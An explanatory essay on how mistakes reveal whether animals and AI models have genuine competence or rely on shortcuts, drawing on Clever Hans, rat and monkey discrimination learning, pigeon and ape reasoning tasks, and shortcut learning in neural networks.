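# Reading error patterns to tell real competence from shortcut learning in AI models

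## Why does a right answer not show how it was reached?

Error analysis is the study of the mistakes that a person, an animal or a machine makes on a test, to find out how it arrives at its answers. In artificial intelligence, researchers apply it to models, which are programs that learn their behaviour from large amounts of data instead of following rules that a programmer wrote. A model may score well on a test because it has the ability the test is meant to measure, or because it learned a simpler rule that happens to produce the right answers there. Nobody can simply look up that rule, because nobody wrote it down. The score is the same either way, but the mistakes often differ. Psychologists who study animals met this problem long before computers existed, and their best-known case involved a horse.

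### Clever Hans

Wilhelm von Osten exhibited his horse Hans in Berlin in the early 1900s. Hans answered questions by tapping out numbers with his forefoot, and he seemed to add, spell, read the calendar and name musical notes. According to Horse Journals' *How Clever Hans Challenged What We Know About Horse Intelligence*, the psychologist Carl Stumpf assembled a commission of 13 experts, who found no trickery. This did not explain how Hans got his answers. In *Clever Hans* (English edition 1911), Stumpf's collaborator Oskar Pfungst reported the experiments that settled the question.

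Pfungst first varied what the questioner knew. He showed the horse cards with numbers on them, sometimes so that nobody present could see the number. Hans tapped correctly in 98% of 42 tests when the questioner knew the answer and in 8% of 49 tests when nobody did. For sums, von Osten and Pfungst each whispered one number into the horse's ear, so that only Hans could know the total. Hans got 3 of 31 right. When the men repeated the sums knowing the answers, he got 29 of 31 right.

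So Hans needed a person who knew the answer, and the answer had to get from that person to the horse somehow. Pfungst put large blinders on him and had the questioner stand sometimes within his view and sometimes outside it. Hans strained so hard to see the questioner that in 11 of the 102 tests it was unclear whether he had succeeded, and Pfungst counted those separately. Hans answered correctly 89% of the time when the questioner was in view and 6% of the time (two of 35) when the questioner was not. He wore the blinders in both cases, so discomfort does not explain the drop. The separate count mattered in another series, where the blinders were too small. In that series, 39 of 108 tests were doubtful, and Hans did well on most of them. Von Osten had classed such tests as ones in which the horse could not see, which made it look as if Hans did not need to see the questioner.

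Hans watched for head movements that people made without knowing it. After asking a question, they leaned forward slightly to look at his foot, and he began to tap. When the taps reached the number they expected, they jerked their heads up so slightly that onlookers missed it, and he stopped.

Pfungst then used the movement to get wrong answers on purpose. He asked for 3 plus 4, stayed bent until the count reached 14, and Hans tapped 14. Twenty-six tests of this sort had similar results. They are better evidence than the tests with blinders. A horse that could add but got flustered when he couldn't see people would also have failed with the blinders on, but he would have had no reason to answer 14.

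Hans's everyday mistakes fit the same explanation. Observers had attributed his frequent one-tap errors to miscounting. Pfungst compared two series of tests in which a Mr Schillings asked the questions. In the first, Schillings was concentrating well, and every error was one tap too few. In the second, he was nervous and easily distracted, and answers one tap too high were as common as right ones, at 40% each. Pfungst thought that a questioner who is concentrating jerks his head too early and a distracted one too late. This evidence is weaker than the rest because it relies partly on Schillings's own account of his state of mind. Still, a horse that was miscounting would be unlikely to err in a direction that changed with the questioner's mood. When nobody knew the answer, the wrong numbers depended on the questioner and had nothing to do with the problem. Von Osten almost always got high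 numbers, while a Count zu Castell got 2, 3 or 4 in thirteen of seventeen answers.

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) tells a similar story about rats that seemed to learn their way through a maze by subtle differences in the colour of its walls, but were in fact smelling the paint. Their success was surprising because rats have only crude colour vision, and it disappeared once the experimenters controlled for smell. The source is a personal communication from the neuroscientist Nicholas Rawlins, so there are no trial counts to inspect as there are for Hans. The case is still useful because the cue came from the paint used to colour the walls, without any human giving the answer away.

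### A small test with a flaw in it

For example, a teacher might set twenty questions, each asking for the largest of three decimal numbers, such as 0.3, 0.52 and 0.814, without noticing that the largest number in every question is also the longest.

*Competence* is the ability the teacher wants to measure, here the ability to compare decimals by size. *Performance* is what a pupil does on the sheet, such as scoring twenty out of twenty. Both terms come from the linguist Noam Chomsky. A *cue* is a feature of the test situation that goes along with the right answer but isn't what the test is meant to measure. The cue here is the length of the number. For Hans it was the jerk of the head, and for the rats it was the smell of paint. A *shortcut* is a decision rule, such as "pick the longest", that relies on a cue. It works on the usual items but fails when the cue doesn't go along with the right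 answer.

If the longest number in every question is also the largest, a pupil who always picks the longest gets the same full marks as one who understands decimals, or one who ignores the decimal point and reads 0.814 as eight hundred and fourteen. Taylor, Bastos and colleagues, in *The signature-testing approach to mapping biological and artificial intelligences*, call this the many-to-one problem. Several different processes can produce the same behaviour, so the behaviour alone doesn't identify the process. They want researchers to look for errors and biases before they look at success. *Brain-Model Evaluations Need the NeuroAI Turing Test* (2025) applies the point to machines, where quite different computations can give identical outputs. Adding two hundred questions with the same flaw would make the teacher more certain that the pupil does well on such questions, but it wouldn't show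 why.

Inferring ability from a score is a fallacy that logicians call affirming the consequent. Guest and Martin (2023), in *On Logical Inference over Brains, Behaviour, and Artificial Neural Networks*, found it in arguments that a model works as the brain does because its output correlates with human data. A model that did what humans do would match the data, but a match does not prove that the model works that way. Inferring that someone understands decimals from full marks is the same mistake, even though understanding decimals does lead to full marks.

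To find out which strategy a pupil used, the teacher needs a *diagnostic item*, a question on which rival strategies lead to different answers. The table shows the answer each of the three pupils would choose.

| Question | Compares by size (right) | Picks the longest | Ignores the decimal point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3, 0.52, 0.814 | 0.814 | 0.814 | 0.814 |
| 0.6, 0.72, 0.415 | 0.72 | 0.415 | 0.415 |
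| 0.42, 0.006, 0.3 | 0.42 | 0.006 | 0.42 |
| 0.5, 0.42, 0.006 | 0.5 | 0.006 | 0.42 |

A *lure* is the wrong answer that a particular shortcut would produce. With 0.6, 0.72 and 0.415, the lure for both faulty rules is 0.415, so a pupil who chooses it has probably not understood decimals, but the teacher cannot tell which rule the pupil used. The question with 0.5, 0.42 and 0.006 separates all three pupils. Pfungst's 14 was also a lure, because he had worked out beforehand that a horse following head movements would give that wrong answer.

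An *error pattern* is which items a pupil misses and which wrong answers the pupil gives, as opposed to how many. Suppose the teacher changes the sheet so that the longest number is the largest in only ten of the twenty questions, and two pupils score ten each. One pupil missed questions all over the sheet and varied between the two wrong numbers. The other missed exactly the ten changed questions and chose the longest number every time. If careless slips fell evenly on the two wrong numbers in each question, all ten would land on the longest only about once in a thousand times ((½)¹⁰ = 1/1,024). The two pupils therefore probably need different lessons, despite their equal scores.

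A single mistake is much weaker evidence. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) treats one failed item as an observation and not yet a diagnosis, since a model may fail it because its text generation is unstable, the wording is ambiguous, or the scoring software misread its answer.

### Shortcuts in trained networks

The flaw in the teacher's sheet is common in machine learning, and the usual way of testing models tends to preserve it. Geirhos and colleagues explain why by sorting decision rules into nested sets. The largest set contains every possible rule, most of them useless. A smaller set contains the rules that fit the training data, the examples from which a model learns. Some of these rules overfit, meaning that they fail on new examples of the same kind. To catch overfitting, researchers set aside a random part of the data before training and test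 the model on it afterwards. The rules that pass this usual test form a smaller set, and only some of them also pass "out-of-distribution" tests, whose items differ systematically from the training data. Geirhos and colleagues call a rule a shortcut if it passes the usual test but fails the out-of-distribution one.

"Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks" (Geirhos et al., 2020) describes a small neural network that learned to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did well on new pictures with the same arrangement, but its accuracy fell to chance when position no longer matched shape. It had learned to go by position rather than shape. At least three rules would have passed the usual test: go by shape, go by position, or count white pixels,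 because the moons were smaller than the stars.

Nothing in the training data favoured shape, so the network's rule was not wrong by the standard of that data. People happen to sort such pictures by shape, but Geirhos and colleagues concede that which solution counts as the intended one depends on who is judging. "Shortcut" therefore describes a mismatch between a rule and somebody's purpose, and one cannot identify a shortcut by looking at the rule alone.

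The same thing happens when more is at stake. Geirhos and colleagues describe a system that detected pneumonia in X-ray scans from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to recognise the hospital, for example by a metal token visible on the scan. It could then make reasonable predictions from the hospital's usual rate of pneumonia while learning little about the disease. A random sample of scans from the old hospitals would have contained the same tokens, so good results on that sample would not have revealed the shortcut.

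Under this definition, however, whether a rule passes a changed test depends on the change. The pupil who ignores the decimal point would do perfectly well on a sheet of questions like 0.42, 0.006 and 0.3. A teacher who was thinking only of the longest-number rule might well write such a sheet and be satisfied.

### What it means to say that a model can do something

If a run of right answers is not enough for an ability, we need to say what is. Philosophers have often held that a person can do something if they would succeed were they to try. The same idea applies to models, provided that "trying" means only that the best explanation of the model's output is that it is directed at the task. This doesn't require the model to want anything. On this view, a model has a capability if there are some conditions, such as a certain question wording or certain program settings, under which it reliably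 succeeds whenever it tries in this sense.

One can check what an answer is based on by changing the question. Changes that matter to the task should change the answer, and other changes should not. Suppose a language model is told to reply "57" whatever comes next, and is then asked for 23 plus 34. Its reply is correct, but it would also be 57 if the question were 24 plus 34, so the model was not adding. With the decimals, the teacher can write 0.3 as 0.3000 without changing its value. A pupil who compares by size still picks 0.814 from 0.3000, 0.52 and 0.814, but the pupil who goes by length and the one who ignores the decimal point now pick 0.3000.

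Requiring reliability rules out lucky guesses. Allowing for conditions means that one failure in bad circumstances does not disprove an ability, just as one mistake in poor light does not disprove an art expert's skill. The requirement about direction rules out coincidence, including when a model repeats answers to test questions that were in its training data. It does not rule out a method just for being simple. If a rule of thumb gave the right answer to every possible question, we could fairly say that a model using it had the ability.

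The definition is hard to apply because it is often unclear which changes are irrelevant. For example, it is hard to say how much one must reword a question before it is new to a model that memorised the original. Behavioural tests also cannot distinguish two processes that give the same answers under all conditions, so telling them apart requires looking inside the model.

### Crediting too much and crediting too little

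People who judge by scores can credit an ability that is absent or miss one that is present. Voudouris, Cheke and Schulz (2025), in *Bringing Comparative Cognition To Computers*, give examples of both errors from animals and machines, with Clever Hans as an example of the first. That error is a greater danger with AI models in one respect, because their training data may already contain the test. *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)* lists this among the reasons why scores may overstate a model's ability. Another is what the computer scientist Subbarao Kambhampati calls approximate retrieval, in which the exact question is not in the training data but the model can piece together an answer from similar ones.

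People pay too little attention to the opposite mistake, which is denying an ability that is present. Early studies concluded that dogs cannot keep track of a hidden object. The experimenters put a reward into a container, moved the container behind a screen, left the reward there and then showed the dog the empty container. The dogs did not reliably find the reward. Voudouris and colleagues recount later research that found the container had distracted the dogs, so they tracked it instead of the reward. Several other measures now suggest that dogs do understand that hidden objects persist. Voudouris and colleagues also describe language models that did poorly on sums with large numbers. These models process text in chunks called tokens, and a token may hold several digits, which makes long numbers awkward to line up. The models did much better when this obstacle was reduced.

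*Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* asks how to tell whether a machine's strange failures are deep or only superficial, a question both examples raise. It is hard to answer partly because the people who set the standard can be biased. *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* calls this bias anthropofabulation, the habit of scoring animals and machines against an inflated view of human abilities.

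Even a diagnostic item can mislead, because a competent pupil may also choose the wrong answer it was designed to attract. If a teacher asks which of 0.6, 0.72 and 0.415 is largest, but a faulty printer leaves out the decimal points, a pupil who understands decimals will see 06, 072 and 0415 and choose the last. A pupil who has never understood what the point is for would give the same wrong answer. To tell the two apart, the teacher would have to reprint the sheet with the decimal points showing.

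## How have animal researchers used mistakes to tell a concept from a cue?

Pfungst could plan his trick questions because he already suspected what Hans was watching. From the 1930s on, psychologists also studied the ordinary mistakes of rats and monkeys for rules that might explain them. Later they designed tasks to test whether an animal had learned a concept or only a cue that happened to go with the reward. A concept here is a rule, such as "pick the one that matches", that also holds for things the animal has never seen.

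### Rats that always go left

In a typical experiment of the time, a rat chose between a bright door and a dark one. The food was always behind the bright door, but the experimenter kept changing which side that door was on. According to *Position Preference and Discrimination Learning* (Goer, 1954), the rat usually does no better than chance for up to about 50 trials and then improves quickly. The psychologist Karl Lashley suggested in 1929 that the early choices are not random. Before his rats responded to the light, they usually went by position, alternated between sides or followed the experimenter's movements, much as Hans had.

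A rat that always goes left finds food half the time, because the bright door is on the left half the time. A rat that chooses at random does equally well, so the two can't be told apart by their scores.

I. Krechevsky worked out a way to tell these rats apart. In papers published in 1932 and 1933, he counted how often each rat's choices fitted a pattern such as "always left", "switch sides every time" or "go to the brighter door". He accepted a pattern if the count was at least three standard deviations above or below what chance would produce. If a rat chooses between two doors at random n times, the standard deviation of its number of left turns is half the square root of n. Over 36 trials, the expected number of left turns is 18 and the standard deviation is 3, so the limits are 9 and 27. A rat choosing at random would reach one of these limits only about once in 250 sets of 36 trials.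 Most of Krechevsky's rats followed some pattern before they solved the problem.

Krechevsky's limit is less strict than it looks, because he checked each record for several patterns, and a rat choosing at random could pass on any one of them. Researchers can now measure this risk by running the same search on simulated random choices. *Abstract rule learning promotes cognitive flexibility in complex environments across species* describes a program that detects strategies in rats' choices. The program found simple strategies in a larger share of trials in 159 sessions with untrained rats than in 10,000 sessions with a simulated random chooser. More complicated strategies, in which the next choice depends on whether the last one was rewarded, turned up no more often in the rats than in shuffled data. So Krechevsky was probably right that untrained rats follow simple rules, but anyone who looks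 for enough complicated rules will find a few even in random choices.

### Hypotheses or by-products?

Krechevsky called the patterns "hypotheses", meaning that the behaviour was systematic and purposeful, involved some abstraction and did not depend entirely on the rat's immediate surroundings. In *The Docile Nature of "Hypotheses"* (1933), he also argued that they were "docile", meaning that the rat changes them depending on whether they lead it to the food. On this view, a rat tries one rule after another and largely ignores the brightness of the doors until it tries the rule about brightness.

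Kenneth Spence, Krechevsky's main opponent, agreed that the rats' early choices were systematic, but he thought that ordinary associative learning, in which rewards and failures strengthen or weaken links between stimuli and actions, would produce them anyway. His view matched neither side of a joke by Bertrand Russell that Dewsbury (2000) repeats in *Comparative cognition in the 1930s*: American rats rush about until they solve the problem by chance, while German rats work it out from their inner consciousness. In *Gradual versus sudden solution of discrimination problems by chimpanzees* (1938), Spence objected that speaking of insight only restates the problem in new terms.

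In Spence's theory, a reward strengthens the rat's tendency to approach everything about the door it chose, including its brightness and its side. A failure weakens these tendencies, strong ones more than weak ones. The rat always goes to the door with the greater total strength. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a rat arrives with a left-turning habit of strength 5 and no other tendencies. Each reward adds 1 to the chosen side and 1 to brightness. Each failure takes 2 from the chosen side but nothing from darkness, which is already at zero.

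| Trial | Bright door | Strength of left door | Strength of right door | Choice | Food? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Left | 5 | 0 | Left | Yes |
| 2 | Right | 6 | 1 | Left | No |
| 3 | Left | 5 | 0 | Left | Yes |
| 4 | Right | 5 | 2 | Left | No |
| 5 | Left | 5 | 0 | Left | Yes |
| 6 | Right | 4 | 3 | Left | No |
| 7 | Left | 5 | 0 | Left | Yes |
| 8 | Right | 3 | 4 | Right | Yes |

The rat goes left seven times in a row and then chooses the bright door every time after that. The rat's tendency to choose the bright door had been growing since the first trial, but its stronger habit of turning left had hidden it. To an observer, the rat would seem to have suddenly switched from one hypothesis to another.

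The two accounts predict different results if the experimenter switches the correct door from bright to dark before the rat shows any sign of learning. A rat that has only been trying out "always left" knows nothing about brightness yet, so the switch should not slow its learning. Spence's rat has something to unlearn, because in the example the bright door already has a strength of 3 after six trials.

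McCulloch and Pratt ran an experiment of this kind in which animals had to tell weights apart. Goer recounts that switching the correct weight early led to more errors on the new problem, and that the number of extra errors was proportional to the number of rewards received before the switch. Most later experiments had the same result, and by 1954 Goer considered it well established that the learning is continuous, although he set out in his thesis to challenge some of Spence's other assumptions.

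This result suggests that the rats learned something about the correct cue while they were going left, but it doesn't challenge the observation that they were going left. Krechevsky's method could identify the rule that described a rat's choices, but finding out where the rule came from required a different experiment.

A newer study of mice, *Dopamine encodes deep network teaching signals for individual learning trajectories*, partly supports both sides. Untrained mice tended to prefer one side, partly because of an initial bias such as handedness and partly because choosing that side had happened to be rewarded more often. This is close to Spence's view. But the early bias also strongly predicted how each mouse used the stimuli much later in training. Lashley had thought that practice before the solution was irrelevant to it, which was clearly wrong for these mice, since their early errors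 gave some indication of how each would learn.

### What monkeys stop doing wrong

Whereas Krechevsky studied how an animal solves one problem, Harry Harlow gave monkeys hundreds of problems in a row and found that they got better at solving new ones. On each problem, a monkey chose between two objects, one of which had food under it. After a few trials with the same pair, Harlow switched to a new pair. The first choice on a new pair can only be a guess, so the second is the earliest that can show whether the monkey has learned from the first. A monkey that makes full use of its first trial will choose the same object again if it found food there and switch to the other if it did not, a rule known as "win-stay, lose-shift".

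*Role of Reinforcement in Discrimination Learning Set in Monkeys* (Medin, 1972) summarises Harlow's 1949 study, which used 344 problems. On the first eight, the monkeys were right on 52% of second trials, hardly better than guessing. On the last 112, they were right on more than 90%. Harlow called this improvement "learning set formation", and many people call it learning to learn.

The rise in the score does not show what had caused the monkeys' errors. In 1950 Harlow sorted these errors into four kinds, which he called error factors. One was *stimulus perseveration*, in which a monkey keeps choosing the same wrong object because it likes that object or is avoiding the other. He measured it by runs of consecutive errors. Another was *position preference*, in which a monkey keeps choosing the same side, whichever object is there. This was common in Krechevsky's rats but was a minor source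 of errors in monkeys.

*Differential cue* errors come from an ambiguity in the first trial. If a monkey finds food under a red box on the left, it cannot tell whether the box or the side marked the food. This ambiguity causes no errors until the box moves to the right. Harlow therefore divided the number of errors on the trial when the correct object first changed sides by the number on similar trials when it had not yet moved. For example, 30 errors after the change and 20 without it would give a ratio of 1.5. A ratio of 1 would mean that the change of side made no difference.

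Harlow scored *response shift* by checking whether a monkey made more errors after a correct choice than after a wrong one. A monkey that does this finds the food and then tries the other object. He attributed this to the monkey's tendency to explore, which would mean that some of these errors did not come from ignorance of where the food was.

The evidence is mixed on whether the monkeys improved by getting rid of bad habits one by one. Runs of perseverative errors became shorter as training went on, but the findings on differential cue errors differ. Harlow reported that these errors declined and that their ratio approached 1. Medin cites a 1953 study by Davis, McDowell and Thorson in which the number of errors also fell, but the ratio, if anything, went up. Suppose a monkey went from 30 errors on trials where the object moved and 20 on trials where it didn't to 6 and 3. Its ratio would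 rise from 1.5 to 2, because its remaining errors would be more concentrated on the trials where the object moved. A researcher who wants to know whether a habit has gone therefore needs to look at its share of the errors as well as their number.

Response shift may even become more prominent with training. In Medin's review, monkeys early in training do better on a problem if their first choice was right, but later they do better if it was wrong. Under Harlow's scoring, this later pattern counts as response shift. It is also hard to explain if reward automatically strengthens whatever the animal has just done, because by then the monkeys make more errors after a rewarded first choice than after an unrewarded one.

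What the monkeys had learned is still open to dispute. Harlow thought a general ability to learn such problems had replaced their hundreds of separate habits, and he doubted they would remember the old pairs. In later experiments, monkeys remembered such pairs well. In one, four monkeys trained extensively on 72 pairs were still about 90% correct after gaps of one to seven months. Medin argues that learning to learn can be explained without complex abstraction. A monkey may come to use its own expectation of food as a cue, and this expectation is similar enough from one problem to the next for the learning to carry over.

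Variety in training seems to matter too, at least for monkeys. One group had 2,000 trials on only six pairs and then did no better on new problems than monkeys without that training. But chimpanzees that had practised a single problem, in which the correct object was repeatedly reversed, were efficient on new problems immediately. Medin says they carried over a win-stay, lose-shift strategy.

Rats at first seemed poor at learning to learn. Zentall (2023), in *Comparative Cognition Research Demonstrates the Similarity between Humans and Other Animals*, points out that the early tests required them to tell objects apart by sight, which is not a rat's best sense. When Slotnick and Katz used smells instead, rats improved about as much as monkeys.

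### Sorting photographs

These experiments all used only two doors or two objects, so the researchers could list the cues in advance. They can't do this with photographs. Herrnstein and Loveland reported in 1964 that pigeons could learn to sort photographs by whether there was a person in them. The people differed in so many ways that no single obvious cue, such as position in the picture, would have been enough to sort the photographs. It was natural to conclude that the pigeons had formed some concept of a person.

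D'Amato and Van Sant (1988) trained monkeys to sort pictures with people from pictures without them. The monkeys learned to do this, but their mistakes suggested that they were relying on features such as reddish patches. A monkey with a concept of a person has no particular reason to be fooled by a reddish patch in a picture with nobody in it, so that kind of mistake is evidence that the monkey is looking for patches.

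More photographs of the same kind would not have revealed this, just as new pictures with the old arrangement did not reveal that the network was sorting stars and moons by position.

Mistakes found in this way are still weaker evidence than Hans's 14 taps, which Pfungst had predicted. Someone who looks through a set of misjudged photographs afterwards can nearly always find something that several of them share, and the pictures the animal judged correctly may share it too. Researchers can test the suspected cue with new pictures, some with reddish patches but no people and others with people but no red. If the monkey gets both kinds wrong, it is relying heavily on the patches. If it does only a little worse than usual, redness may be one of several features it uses, much as a person might use several features to recognise somebody far away.

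### Same or different?

A concept such as "same" is easier to test than "person", because it doesn't depend on any particular appearance. Two red lights are the same, and so are two crosses. Researchers can therefore run a clean *transfer test*, which uses new items that keep the concept but remove or change the cues from training.

In a matching task, a pigeon sees a sample and has to peck whichever of two other stimuli matches it. B. F. Skinner thought that pigeons learn this without any idea of sameness. They could learn a separate chain for each sample, such as "after a circle, peck the circle". Zentall describes an experiment he ran with Hogan to test whether pigeons learn such chains or the relation itself. They trained some pigeons to choose the matching shape and others to choose the nonmatching one, using only a circle and a plus. Then they replaced the shapes with red and green.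 Half of the pigeons still had to follow the relation they had learned, and the other half had to learn the opposite one.

A pigeon that had learned only chains about circles and pluses would have to start again with the colours, whichever group it was in. But the birds that kept the same relation showed "significant savings" compared with those that had to reverse it, meaning that they needed less training on the new task. Something about the relation had therefore carried over from shapes to colours. However, part of the difference could have arisen because the old relation hindered the birds that had to reverse it. Savings are also a weaker result than getting the colours right from the first trial.

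Other experiments used many more stimuli. Katz and Wright showed pigeons two photographs in turn and rewarded them for pecking the second if it matched the first, and for pecking a white square if it did not. The pigeons learned this well and could then do it with photographs they had never seen. Wasserman and colleagues used arrays of small pictures that were either all the same or all different, and the pigeons again succeeded with new pictures. When the experimenters mixed matching and non-matching pictures in one array, the birds' responses changed gradually with the mixture. Pigeons following a strict rule that one odd picture makes an array "different" would have changed their responses abruptly as soon as an odd picture appeared. The gradual change suggests that the birds were judging how varied the pictures were. Most people would accept that as a concept of some kind, but it is not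 quite what "same" and "different" usually mean.

In a more recent experiment, Zentall's group examined which part of the display the pigeons were using. After a red sample, the choices were red and yellow; after yellow, yellow and green; after green, green and blue; and after blue, blue and red. Some pigeons had to choose the match and others the non-match. In the test, the experimenters replaced one of the two choices with a colour the bird had never seen with that sample.

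A pigeon that is shown red, then offered red and yellow, can be trained to choose yellow. It may have learned to peck yellow after red, or it may have learned to avoid the red option. Experimenters can test this by replacing one of the two options with blue. If they replace yellow, a bird that avoids red can still choose correctly, but a bird looking for yellow cannot find it. If they replace red, the bird looking for yellow has no trouble, but the bird that avoids red has nothing to avoid. The results indicated that pigeons trained this way had learned to reject the option that matched the first color, while pigeons trained on matching had learned to select it.

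Zentall takes this as evidence that sameness is quite a natural concept for pigeons. The replacement test rules out "after red, peck yellow". On its own, though, it leaves open the possibility that the birds learned four separate rules of the form "after red, avoid red", because they had seen each colour with its match many times. Such rules wouldn't help birds that were trained on shapes and then tested on colours, so the earlier experiment with Hogan partly fills this gap.

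### Four cups and a simple rule

Great apes have been tested on a harder relation, "one or the other". In the four-cup task, an experimenter works behind a screen to hide one piece of food in each of two pairs of cups, so the ape can't see which cup in each pair has it. Then the experimenter uncovers one cup or, in another version, the ape chooses one. If that cup is empty, the other cup in the pair must have food, and the ape should stay with that pair. If it has food, the other cup must be empty, and the ape should switch to the other pair.

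Jones and Call (2025), in *Contrasting two versions of the 4-cup 2-item disjunctive syllogism task*, first tested 19 apes at Twycross Zoo in England. An ape choosing at random would switch to the other pair two-thirds of the time, because that pair has two of the three remaining cups. When the experimenter uncovered the first cup, the apes switched 60% of the time if it was empty and 69% if it had food, a small difference in the right direction. Two individuals did far better in the version where they made the first choice themselves. An orangutan switched after 7.7% of empty cups and 89.5% of full ones, and a gorilla after 14.3% and 66.7%.

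The orangutan and the gorilla also stayed with the right pair significantly more than half the time, which is better than a simpler account of ape reasoning predicts. Leahy and Carey have proposed that apes do not keep both possibilities in mind. On their account, an ape guesses where each piece of food is and treats the guess as fact. If an empty cup proves one guess wrong, the ape revises that guess but is no more certain of the new one than of its guess about the other pair, so it should stay with the right pair only half the time.

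An ape could also pass by following the rule "win-switch, lose-stay", which means going to the other pair after finding food and staying with the same pair after finding nothing. This rule always gives the right second choice in this task. An ape can follow it without thinking about where the food went, so it is a shortcut, like picking the longest decimal.

To distinguish reasoning from use of the rule, Jones and Call added control trials in which both pieces of food went into the same pair of cups. An ape that kept track of where the food went should choose both cups of that pair. An ape using the rule will make one of two mistakes. It will either find food and then switch to the empty pair, or start with the empty pair and stay there. The table gives all four possible outcomes and how often each would occur if an ape chose both cups at random.

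| First choice | Second choice | Fits win-switch, lose-stay? | Share if choosing at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full pair | Same pair (correct) | No | 1/6 |
| Full pair | Other pair | Yes | 1/3 |
| Empty pair | Same pair | Yes | 1/6 |
| Empty pair | Other pair | No | 1/3 |

Nine Twycross apes that had beaten chance in some part of the first experiment took part again, along with six chimpanzees from Edinburgh Zoo that had not been in it. If the Twycross apes had learned the rule from the rewards in the first experiment, they should have made more errors that fit the rule than the newcomers. Instead, they made such errors on 37.0% of these trials, compared with 54.2% for the Edinburgh chimpanzees, although the overall pattern of outcomes did not differ reliably between the groups (p = 0.111). Jones and Call conclude that the Twycross apes had not learned the rule in this way.

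The shares are also not very high for apes that were supposedly following a rule. Choosing at random would produce such errors half the time, so half of an ape's choices can fit a rule that it isn't using. That baseline is probably too low, because only about 20% of first choices went to the empty pair, so the apes evidently knew something about where the food was. An ape that started that well and then picked its second cup at random would make these errors on about 60% of trials (0.8 × 2/3 + 0.2 × 1/3). Neither group reached that figure.

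The ordinary trials, which Jones and Call mixed in with the controls, support the same conclusion. A win-switch, lose-stay rule would still have worked perfectly on those trials, but neither group switched reliably more often after finding food than after finding nothing. The Twycross apes had done so before. Those apes seem to have stopped choosing correctly and to have dropped any rule that might have led them to the correct choices.

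The two best performers, the orangutan and the gorilla, are harder to judge. In the control trials, they made all their first choices from the full pair, so they were paying attention to the hiding. They then sometimes switched to the empty pair, which fits the rule. But an ape that was overloaded and guessing would also do this, and a chimpanzee from Edinburgh made the same mistakes with no earlier training on the task. Since these apes never started with the empty pair, the trials couldn't test whether they would have stayed there, which is the "lose-stay" half of the rule.

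Jones and Call found no evidence that the apes could apply the inference flexibly. They suggest that some apes may have reasoned at first and then fallen back on a rule of thumb, since the first experiment involved many demanding trials for small rewards. They also doubt that the four-cup task is a good test of reasoning in apes. Both groups of apes had earlier passed a two-cup task that required the same kind of inference, and keeping track of two pieces of food among four cups may have been too much for their memory or attention.

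## What do mistakes in ordering tasks reveal about reasoning?

The four-cup task requires an ape to work out something it hasn't seen. Researchers have studied another inference of this kind, called *transitive inference*, in many more species. For example, someone who hears that Alice is taller than Betty, and Betty taller than Carol, can work out that Alice is taller than Carol. At least 20 animal species have passed some version of the test, and researchers now give it to neural networks too.

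### Five items and one useful pair

Three people are too few for a good test. Alice is only described as taller and Carol only as shorter, so a child could give the right answer without using Betty. As Zentall explains, Bryant and Trabasso avoided this flaw by teaching children four pairs made from five rods. Jean Piaget had found that only children over about seven could solve ordering problems consistently. Bryant and Trabasso suspected that younger children failed because they forgot what they were told, so they also drilled the pairs thoroughly. With this training, four-year-olds could solve the problems consistently too.

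In the animal version, the subject sees two pictures at a time from a set of five. It gets food for choosing A over B, B over C, C over D and D over E. It then sees new pairs. Most of these include A or E, and they are uninformative because an animal can get them right by remembering that choosing A always brought food and choosing E never did. The only new pair without A or E is B and D. Each was the right choice in one of its training pairs and the wrong choice in the other. If the animal has seen all the training pairs equally often, neither picture seems to have the better record, so choosing B looks like reasoning from "B over C" and "C over D".

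In *Transitive Inference Formation in Pigeons* (1991), von Fersen, Wynne and colleagues reported that four pigeons that had learned the training pairs chose B over D on 87.5% of the tests. The tests gave no food, so the birds could not have learned the answer from them. The researchers proposed that reward alone had made B more attractive than D, and did not conclude that pigeons reason.

### How rewards can put B above D

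In their *value transfer theory*, a picture gets some value from its own rewards and a little more from the winning picture beside it. In the version that best fitted the pigeon data, a picture's total value is its own value plus a fraction, *a*, of the total value of the picture that beats it. In the table, *a* = 0.2, and a picture's own value is 2 if it always wins, 1 if it wins half the time and 0 if it never wins.

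| Picture | Own value | Value from the picture that beats it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | none | 2 |
| B | 1 | 0.2 × 2 = 0.4 | 1.4 |
| C | 1 | 0.2 × 1.4 = 0.28 | 1.28 |
| D | 1 | 0.2 × 1.28 = 0.256 | 1.256 |
| E | 0 | 0.2 × 1.256 = 0.251 | 0.251 |

A bird that simply picks the more valuable picture will choose B over D. B appeared next to A, which is always the correct choice, while D appeared next to C, which is correct only half the time.

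The theory also accounts for the birds' mistakes, if the birds make fewer mistakes when the two values are further apart. Subjects usually make fewer errors on items that are further apart in the order (the *symbolic distance effect*). In the table, B and D differ by 0.144, more than B and C (0.12) or C and D (0.024). Subjects also make fewer errors on pairs that include an end item (the *end-item effect*), and in the table A and B differ by 0.6 and D and E by about 1. Some studies find a third pattern, the *memorisation effect*, in which subjects do better on the pairs they were trained on than the distance effect suggests.

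When von Fersen and colleagues added a new picture at each end of the series, D and E went from the easiest pair to the hardest, which confirmed a more surprising prediction. The birds' errors were not symmetrical, as they should have been if the birds had filled in a mental list from both ends.

*Reinforcement accounts for transitive inference performance* (Wynne, 1995) showed that value need not pass between pictures. In Wynne's error-correcting model, each reward raises the chosen picture's value towards a ceiling and each failure lowers it, by an amount that depends on how far the outcome was from what the bird expected. Choosing A is always rewarded, so its value climbs quickly and the bird soon stops choosing B when A is there. B therefore fails less often. As B's value rises, the bird also chooses C over B less often, so C fails less too. This effect is weaker because B's value took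 longer to rise, and it is weaker still for D. The values end up in the right order, and the model also produces the distance and end-item effects.

A subject that compares places on a mental line would also show a distance effect, because distant places are easier to tell apart. The effect therefore can't distinguish a mental line from either kind of value learning. It does count against step-by-step reasoning, the most obvious kind, as von Fersen and colleagues pointed out. A subject that recalls "B over C" and then "C over D" needs more steps for items further apart, so it should make more errors on them, which is the opposite of the usual pattern. If each step succeeds 95% of the time and one wrong step makes the answer wrong, two steps succeed 90% of the time and six only 74%.

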